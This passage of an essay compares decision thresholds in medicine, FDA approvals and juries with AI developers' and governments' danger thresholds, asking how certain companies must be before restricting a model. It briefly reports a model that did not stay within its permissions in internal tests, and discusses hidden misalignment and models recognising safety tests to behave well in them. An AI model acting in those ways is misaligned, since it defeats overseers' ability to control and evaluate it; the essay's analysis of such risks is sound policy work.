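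NICE's decisions were fairly uniform compared with those of doctors. If the fitted curve continues the same way, NICE would reject about 10% of treatments costing £15,000 per year of health gained and 90% of those costing £65,000, roughly a fourfold range in how much a year of health is worth. For the middle 80% of glaucoma specialists, the relative weight of the two errors varied about sevenfold. During the years studied, NICE moved from an unwritten limit of £30,000 to a published range of £20,000–£30,000. Publishing the range may have made its decisions more uniform, but so may its committees, its standard method and having a single budget to protect. Dakin and colleagues found no evidence that the threshold in NICE's decisions changed over time, and they didn't test whether the decisions became more uniform.

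NICE's current range is £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) reports that this is the first formal increase since NICE began in 1999. The new range applies to all medicines and other technologies in NICE's standard appraisals, including those already under way. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, in addition to the 70 or so it already approves. It uses a separate range of £100,000–£300,000 for very rare diseases, because companies find it hard to develop and test medicines for so few patients. The top of the new standard range is still below the £40,000 that Dakin and colleagues inferred from the older decisions.

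A trade deal is an awkward reason to raise the threshold, given the threshold's purpose. NICE has said that the threshold should represent the health that other patients lose when the NHS spends its fixed budget on a new treatment. By that definition, a trade deal could justify a higher threshold only if it reduced that loss, for example because the government gave the NHS more money. But NICE also argues that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health, and the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* gives ministers a limited power to set the threshold. The government acknowledged concerns about political interference in its response to a consultation.

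### How sure should the FDA be that a drug works?

When the FDA decides on a new drug, it has to judge whether the drug works at all, which is a question of certainty. By custom, it relies on trials in which an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that a drug that passes really works also depends on how many of the tested drugs work, so it isn't simply 97.5%. Suppose 10 of every 100 drugs tested work, and the trials detect 9 of them. About 2 of the other 90 will also pass, so roughly a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. If half of all tested drugs worked, under 3% of those that pass would be ineffective.

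In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the error rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They assumed that a drug is equally likely to work or to have only side effects. For the harm of approving a useless drug, they used the average harm from medical treatment, 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For the harm of rejecting a drug that works, they used the severity of the disease under existing treatments. They also counted harm to patients in the trial and the harm of delay, since larger trials take longer.

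The last column of the table shows how likely a drug must be to work before the FDA should approve it, according to Pauker and Kassirer's formula with 0.07 as H and the severity of the disease as B.

| | Severity | Best error rate | Patients in each half of the trial | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 | 13% |
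| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 | 21% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |
| Customary standard | – | 2.5% | 1,345 | 75% |

The customary standard in the table, which is for a trial that would detect 90% of effective drugs, makes sense only if approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting a useful one. But by Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures for pancreatic cancer, rejecting a useful drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

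In the published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give a best error rate of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. They conclude that a rate of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

The conclusion about prostate cancer depends on trial size. By the 2015 figures, a drug for prostate cancer needs a 58% chance of working, which is less than the 75% implied by the customary standard. The best error rate for prostate cancer is below 2.5% only because the model also recommends a trial almost twice as large, which can reduce both kinds of error. In a trial of the customary size, the same harms would give a best error rate of about 4% for prostate cancer and 18% for pancreatic cancer. So if the FDA can't make companies run larger trials, the model suggests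 the customary standard is too strict for both diseases.

The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works, as judged before the trial, were 60% instead of 50%, the best error rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, and more than half of useless drugs would pass. The calculation also crudely assigns the same average harm to every drug's side effects, though a cancer drug may do far more damage than most treatments. Still, a fixed error rate is hard to defend for diseases whose severity differs 14-fold, unless other parts of the approval process compensate.

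The FDA's standard uses one error rate for every disease, but the decision threshold can still vary because it also depends on the size of the trial and on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. A single error rate also can't reflect the severity of the disease, although US regulations on drugs for life-threatening illnesses provide for taking severity into account. The FDA reviews some drugs for serious diseases faster, or accepts indirect measures of benefit, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a different error rate in its published descriptions of these programmes. They studied the standard rather than the FDA's approvals, so they can't show how often its reviewers make exceptions.

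### Jurors

Courts in criminal cases tell jurors to convict only if they are sure beyond a reasonable doubt, generally without saying what probability of guilt that means. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports that many people consider wrongful acquittals as bad as wrongful convictions, or worse, which implies a threshold of 50% or less. A juror who says she must be 90% sure but rates the two errors as equally bad contradicts herself in the same way as the clinicians in the tuberculosis studies. Jurors' thresholds do differ considerably depending on whether researchers ask for the required certainty directly or calculate it from ratings of the possible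 verdicts. As with clinicians, the rating scale may produce some of this gap. Publishing the standard in words has not made jurors share the law's view of the two errors. Jurors also have less excuse than regulators for using different thresholds, since the law sets the same standard of proof for all of them and doesn't let them lower it because a trial is expensive or because many people fear the defendant.

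## What thresholds for AI danger have developers and governments stated?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published many thresholds for danger, but nearly all of them concern what a system can do, with hardly any covering how sure the company must be that the system can do it. Jurors, by comparison, have a rule, however vague, about how sure they must be before they convict. Governments have mostly built on the companies' work. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company policies served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act.

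### Capability, certainty and risk

Suppose a company promises to add safeguards to any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. To apply this rule, the company needs a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the safeguards. It must also decide how likely a model must be to have this ability before it adds them. And it needs a risk threshold, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept.

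The required certainty corresponds to the clinician's decision threshold, the dangerous ability to the disease, and tests of the model to blood tests and scans. Tests of the model can miss an ability if testers don't find the instructions that bring it out. They can also give a false positive, because a model that answers written questions about viruses well may still be little help in a laboratory.

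A company with a risk threshold can calculate the certainty it should require. Suppose it accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a mass killing. It believes that a model with the dangerous ability would add a 1 in 1,000 chance per year if it had no safeguards. Write q for the probability that the model has the ability. The expected risk is q/1,000, which stays within the limit only if

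q ≤ (1/100,000) / (1/1,000) = 1%.

If q is above 1%, the company has to add safeguards. If these prevent nine attacks in ten, it can release the model with them as long as q is no higher than 10%. Above 10%, it shouldn't release the model at all. Pauker and Kassirer's formula would also include the safeguards' drawbacks. If these are close to zero, the company should use the safeguards even when q is well below 1%.

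A company with only a capability threshold can't do this calculation. Its managers may agree that q is 5% and still disagree about what the policy requires.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets four capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Two concern chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The third threshold concerns AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns systems that automate research or dramatically accelerate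 it.

Anthropic attaches numbers to several of these. The rare experts number in the hundreds, the well-funded team might have millions of dollars, and the new weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate.

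None of these numbers is a probability. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. In ordinary English, to expect something is to think it more likely than not, while a plausible explanation might have a probability of only 20%. The threshold seems to require different degrees of certainty about the two facts, and readers have to guess what they are.

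Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which from October 2024 had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. The May 2025 version let a model keep its existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away". For research ability, Anthropic planned to test for an easier skill, since a model that lacked it would also lack the harder one. This works like a very sensitive blood test, which can rule out a disease when negative but proves little when positive.

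In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and it now considers the research threshold met if it determines that one of the conditions holds. A company that sees a 30% chance that its models have crossed a threshold can't rule it out, but it can hardly determine that they have. The new wording therefore probably raised the probability at which the threshold takes effect. Anthropic explained the rewrite differently, saying that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the lead to careless ones.

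Anthropic once had a numerical safety margin too. It tried to design its tests so that a model that passed could grow sixfold before reaching a threshold. It dropped this requirement in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the margin should be. Such a margin protects against surprises, but it is measured in ability, so a developer still has to decide how sure it must be that a model lies outside it.

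The policy's strongest words about certainty concern Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies only if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures, delaying if necessary, when it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

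Anthropic also uses words, not numbers, to describe the risk it will accept. Its original policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable whatever other companies did. Its current policy recommends ways to keep that risk "reliably low" across the industry, but Anthropic can't commit to following these recommendations alone. Anthropic also promises to explain whether the benefits of its own models justify their risks, but it doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given amount of risk.

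### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

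One sign that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The baselines differ, and OpenAI's High level would come earlier, but a company whose pace had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical one. The two companies would then disagree about whether to sound an alarm even if they were equally certain of the facts.

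Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development. OpenAI says it evaluates the likelihood of severe harm, but doesn't specify how low that likelihood must be, or how sure the company must be that a model is High or Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, points out that OpenAI also had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

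In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers with a plausible and measurable route to severe harm. If he is right, the framework doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to consider how probable a danger is if they can't measure it.

### Google DeepMind, the EU and the American states

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) comes closest to separating how capable a model is from how certain the company is of that capability. It lists "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards, and provides for alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may be approaching such a level. The company can then begin preparing while it is still unsure. But an alert threshold is a test score, and the probability that a model with that score has the dangerous ability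 depends on how good the test is.

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, sort the risk into tiers based mainly on what the model can do, and justify which risks they consider acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their estimates, but each developer chooses its own tiers and margin and may give the estimates in words instead of numbers.

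California's law, SB 53, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose such a risk, but the law lets them choose those thresholds. One company could take "material" to mean a 1% chance and another a 10% chance.

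The New York legislature at first went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

A government can also set how certain it must be before it may intervene. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill because it seemed to create an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a release. If officials had to be 95% sure that a model was dangerous, for example, that would imply that blocking a safe model is 19 times as bad as letting a dangerous one through.

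| | What the system can do | Certainty required | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Four thresholds, including a doubling of AI progress | "Observe or expect" for the doubling | Justified by the benefits |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High and Critical levels | Not stated | "Sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical capability levels | Alert thresholds based on test results | No figure |
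| EU code (July 2025) | Tiers that the developer chooses | A safety margin that the developer chooses | What the developer can justify |
| California (2025) | Thresholds that the developer chooses | Not stated | No limit, but a definition of catastrophic risk |

None of the five gives a probability for the certainty required.

### What OpenAI's decisions reveal

Without a published number, outsiders have to infer how certain companies need to be from what they do, as researchers infer doctors' thresholds from their choices. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological risks. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

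These decisions show that OpenAI adds the safeguards for a High model before it has proof that the model is High, but not how probable it must think this is. If OpenAI thought there was a 60% chance that ChatGPT agent was High, its threshold could be anywhere below 60%, and if it thought the chance was 5%, its threshold must be below 5%. The threshold may also differ between levels. A low probability can justify a filter that blocks some questions about viruses, because the filter disrupts little, but halting the development of a new model disrupts a great deal and so may require a higher probability.

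OpenAI's statements about its model GPT-6 Astra grew more definite over time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. By 18 August, it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on its use for hacking.

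This sequence resembles the brackets that Eisenberg and Hershey drew around doctors' thresholds, but it lacks the probabilities needed to locate OpenAI's threshold for a public warning. "Cannot rule out" can't be the literal standard, because a careful company can never rule out such an ability completely. OpenAI began to consider the possibility worth announcing at some probability above zero.

The release itself is weaker evidence about this kind of certainty, because OpenAI had already decided that Astra was Critical. It still had to judge whether the restrictions reduced the risk enough. That depends on whether the restrictions work, which is also uncertain, and OpenAI's framework has no number for this uncertainty either.

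In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. The decision suggests that OpenAI found the risk of similar behaviour after release too high, but we can't infer its threshold, because a company could shelve a product at a 5% risk of serious damage or at a 50% risk.

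### Anthropic's upper weapons threshold

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

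These statements are compatible, because CB-2 requires a model to replace a rare expert, and a model can help a team a great deal without doing that. So the decision may reflect where Anthropic put the capability threshold more than how much certainty it required. Anthropic had revised CB-2's definition on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, to match the threat more closely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, adds that the company holds its judgment on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". A system card is the safety document that accompanies a model. If "some uncertainty" means a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic requires a probability above 10% before it declares CB-2 crossed. If it means 40%, Anthropic requires more than 40%, and must think that a false alarm is at least two thirds as bad as a missed danger.

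Missing a danger here might not do much harm, because Fable 5.1 already had Fable 5's biological safeguards. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, extended to more uses. A wrong judgment would do less harm the more of those uses the existing safeguards already cover.

Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discusses the same judgment about the next release, from November 2026. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on demanding biological tasks, and 13 of the 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Yet no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2, but asks what score would have crossed it. Unless Anthropic sets that score in advance, it could read a 4 or a 5 as one more small improvement.

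### A threshold of two

Anthropic's research threshold should be easier to check, because it contains a number that the company can measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covered models up to 15 July, stated that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Anthropic gave a private version of the report to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

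A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for the difference to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Whether the threshold counts as crossed in July therefore depends only on how much certainty is required. It was crossed if a company must act on anything it can't rule out, but not if it must act only on what is more likely than not.

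METR's later estimate raises the same problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true factor is at least 2 is roughly 40%. At that probability, declaring the threshold crossed makes sense if a missed crossing is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting for the whole interval to lie above 2 would make sense only if a false alarm were far worse than a missed crossing.

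This 40% is only a rough guide to Anthropic's threshold, which also requires Anthropic to judge what the rate of progress would have been without significant help from AI, and whether automation plausibly explains the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Productivity is also a poor measure of progress. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the measured pace of progress had not quite doubled.

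Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would help other developers speed up too. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold already looked crossed.

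On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

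The announcement is the best evidence so far of how certain Anthropic needs to be, because the policy allows it to act on an expectation. If Anthropic used "expect" in its ordinary sense, it thought a doubling more likely than not. But it withheld some of its forecasts, so readers can't tell whether it was 51% or 95% sure. The setting may also have mattered, because a company might declare a threshold crossed at a lower probability in a prospectus than in a safety report. A company about to sell shares can be sued for failing to warn investors of a risk, and it loses less by warning them needlessly.

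The declaration also counts against a prediction in *Anthropic Risk Report* by Mowshowitz, a critic of the company. He expected that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic did revise its research threshold in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if progress would have slowed by half without AI and AI only keeps it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but it isn't accelerating. The distinction is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. In November, Anthropic declared the revised threshold met, though it could have kept arguing about the measurements.

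It is less clear what the declaration changes. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, and seek outside review of its risk reports. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was also considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of AI development. Anthropic also slowed the development of new models by six weeks. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the delay would run until January, that it was not a response to any incident, and that the company would extend it if unsatisfied with its progress. So a company can restrict itself without waiting for a model to cross a threshold, which makes its threshold even harder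 to infer from its actions.

### Ratings of "low" and "very low"

Anthropic often describes risk in words that sound like probabilities. In the August report it argued that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues harmful goals across many situations, was "very unlikely". It gave four arguments for this, but from each one it concluded only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

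Several weak arguments that a model is safe can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds that the model is dangerous start at 1 to 1, and each of four arguments cuts them to a third. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four arguments depend on the same tests, and the model can recognise those tests and behave well in them, the four together may lower the odds little more than one would, which would leave a probability of about 25%.

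In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity tests. According to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain. This is a precaution like OpenAI's, though the change of label doesn't show how much the estimated probability rose.

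In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer can judge that an argument is too weak for its conclusion, but without a risk threshold, neither the reviewer nor the developer can say whether a slightly higher risk would have changed any decision.

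### Numbers for acceptable risk

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked how likely a catastrophe is, not how likely it would have to be before someone should act. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Two researchers who both say 5% may disagree about whether companies should stop at once or carry on, just as two doctors who agree on a patient's risk may disagree about treatment.

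Amodei's own statements also don't specify an acceptable level of risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks and admit outside evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Evaluators with full access could narrow the uncertainty about what a model can do, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

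In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that companies should define how much risk they will accept and use this to help set their capability thresholds, but should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people ultimately care about, but say estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to apply them directly. They think regulators should eventually set the limits, since governments have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risks the public must bear.

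The estimates are unreliable, which is a serious problem because people who agree completely on how much risk to accept can still end up with very different thresholds for action. In the example of the company that accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a mass killing, the required certainty was 1%, assuming that an unprotected model with the dangerous ability would add a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the model would really add a 1 in 10,000 chance, the required certainty rises to 10%. If it would add a 1 in 100,000 chance, the company would never need safeguards to stay within its limit.

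## What does the clinical record predict about judgments of AI danger?

Nobody seems to have measured AI developers' decision thresholds the way researchers have measured doctors'. But the clinical studies support five predictions, some much more strongly than others, about how developers and regulators decide whether to restrict a model. Restricting a model here means adding safeguards, delaying its release or withholding it.

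### People will restrict at very different probabilities

Developers and regulators with the same evidence will probably restrict a model at widely different probabilities of danger. Doctors who have read the same facts disagree about the threshold for treatment. When Djulbegovic and colleagues described an embolism treatment with a poor balance of benefit and harm, participants' ratings of the two possible errors, treating unnecessarily and failing to treat, implied thresholds anywhere from 5% to 95%.

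Regulators in other industries also disagree. Koessler and colleagues' article on risk thresholds for AI cites a survey of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The UK's safety commission accepted a probability of 1 in a million per year for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office accepted 1 in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels. Some difference is reasonable because the activities differ, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain that way.

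The closest thing to a measurement for AI is a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The practitioners estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths, and said how much of this risk they would tolerate while the United States pursued leadership in AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% put the probability at or above their own limit, but only 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. If both figures concern the same people and the same period, at least 21% had a limit below 5%. The 39% who put the probability below their limit would tolerate more risk than they expected. These percentages don't show how far apart the limits were.

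People also disagree about the probability. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. So if a regulator wants to restrict a model and its developer doesn't, they may have the same threshold but different estimates of the probability.

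A fair test would therefore give everyone the same probability. The prediction would fail if nearly everyone then switched from releasing to restricting at about the same point, for example if the middle 80% of participants differed less than twofold in how they weigh the two errors. That spread was about sevenfold for glaucoma specialists and fourfold for NICE.

### Decisions will not fit the harms people state

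Take an invented developer whose managers say that releasing a dangerous model would be 999 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, they should restrict a model if the probability that it is dangerous is above

1 / (1 + 999) = 0.1%.

In practice they restrict only at 5% or more. That threshold makes sense if a dangerous release is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as a needless delay. Suppose they think their next model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and they release it. If we count the harm of a needless delay as 1 and that of a dangerous release as 999, releasing the model has an expected harm of 0.02 × 999, or about 20, compared with 0.98 for delaying it.

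The managers' decisions and their stated values differ by a factor of about 53. Among the tuberculosis clinicians in four countries, the overall and itemised weights differed by a factor of 32. But nearly all the evidence of such contradictions comes from tuberculosis, so the prediction of inconsistency is less well supported than the one about disagreement.

The managers may also have left something out of their statement. Suppose they believe that any delay raises the probability that a rival releases an equally dangerous model by 5 percentage points. Delaying a safe model then does 1 + 0.05 × 999 ≈ 51 units of harm, and delaying a dangerous one prevents only 0.95 × 999 ≈ 949. The threshold becomes 51/(51 + 949) = 5.1%, almost exactly the one they use.

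Researchers would therefore have to ask the managers about rivals and any other downside of delay before calling them inconsistent. The prediction would fail if, after such questions, most people's decisions implied a ratio within a factor of two of the one they stated.

### Wording will move the threshold

A policy might require restrictions when testers "cannot rule out" a danger, or only when someone "has shown" it. Suppose that ruling out a danger means getting its probability below 5%, and showing it means getting the probability above 95%. A missed danger then counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm under the first policy, and one nineteenth as bad under the second. These weightings differ 361-fold, yet a committee could choose between the phrases without discussing either error.

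The clinical evidence for an effect of wording is indirect. Several doctors in Colorado seem to have misread a question about ruling out disease, and students' thresholds for resistant tuberculosis depended on the method used to elicit them, but both cases involved more than a difference in phrasing.

A direct test could describe a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous in two ways. Half of the participants would read that testers can't rule out that the model is dangerous, and the other half would read that testers haven't shown that it is. Researchers could run the test with and without the 10% figure. The prediction would fail if both halves restricted the model equally often. If the wording mattered only when the figure was missing, developers could avoid the problem by publishing such figures.

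### Better estimates alone will not align decisions

Suppose a developer would restrict a model if the chance that it is dangerous were at least 20%, and a regulator would do so at 1%. The developer thinks the chance is 0.5%, and the regulator thinks it is 30%. If a new test convinces both that the chance is 5%, they will still disagree about whether to restrict the model. They would agree only if the test convinced them that the chance was below 1%, or 20% or higher.

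Better probability estimates have sometimes left clinicians' decisions unchanged. Clinicians in Pennsylvania learned to estimate the probability of a throat infection more accurately but kept prescribing as before. De Alencastro and colleagues found that the general practitioners they studied often misjudged probabilities but still managed patients in line with recommendations, and they suggest that numbers may not matter in decision-making.

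Other researchers disagree. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, argues that doctors' treatment decisions often depend on how likely they think each outcome is, citing several surveys about prescribing. Simianu, Grounds and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, note that people facing uncertain losses make choices closer to the economically best ones when given information about probabilities.

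Better estimates could also reduce disagreement about decisions more in AI than in medicine, because people disagree so much about how dangerous AI is. The prediction is only that some disagreement would remain. That prediction would be wrong if developers and regulators who accepted the same intermediate estimate, such as 5%, nearly all made the same decision. Agreement at 0.001% or 90% would be little evidence against it, since people with very different thresholds should agree there anyway.

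### Discussion may unite a group without uniting groups

The members of a committee may come to agree on a threshold that differs from another committee's, as happened in the two HIV groups that Jacobs and colleagues studied.

But people can accept a common threshold without changing their own minds. Two of the study's seven groups weighed the harms twice, and the width of the confidence intervals reflects how much their members differed each time. The interval narrowed by about a third in the HIV group but widened by about 70% in the other, a tuberculosis group. The four tuberculosis groups ended up close together, so separate groups don't always diverge.

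In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for a structured discussion. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, after the discussion, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, more than a hundredfold difference. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and it asked them for probabilities of catastrophe, not for thresholds.

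To test the prediction, researchers would need to assign people at random to several groups. The prediction would fail if thresholds within each group stayed as far apart as they were before the discussion, or if the groups ended up no further apart than expected by chance.

### Too late or too early?

The clinical record doesn't show whether developers will restrict too late or too early. The tuberculosis clinicians demanded too much certainty by their own figures, but the practitioners in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* seemed to act too readily. When a positive test left a patient with at most an 11% chance of disease, 78% of practitioners would treat for cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) and 71% for a urinary tract infection. They overestimated the probability of disease, so they may have treated early despite high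 thresholds.

Developers could misjudge danger in either direction, and so restrict too early or too late whatever their thresholds.

The direction of the error may also depend on where the right threshold lies. If people tend to give answers near the middle of a scale, they will restrict too late when the right threshold is 0.1% and too early when it is 80%. A threshold of 80% could be right for a model that might produce slightly more convincing spam, if the only way to prevent the spam were to withhold a useful product. For catastrophic dangers, the right threshold is probably low, which is a weak reason to expect developers to act too late.

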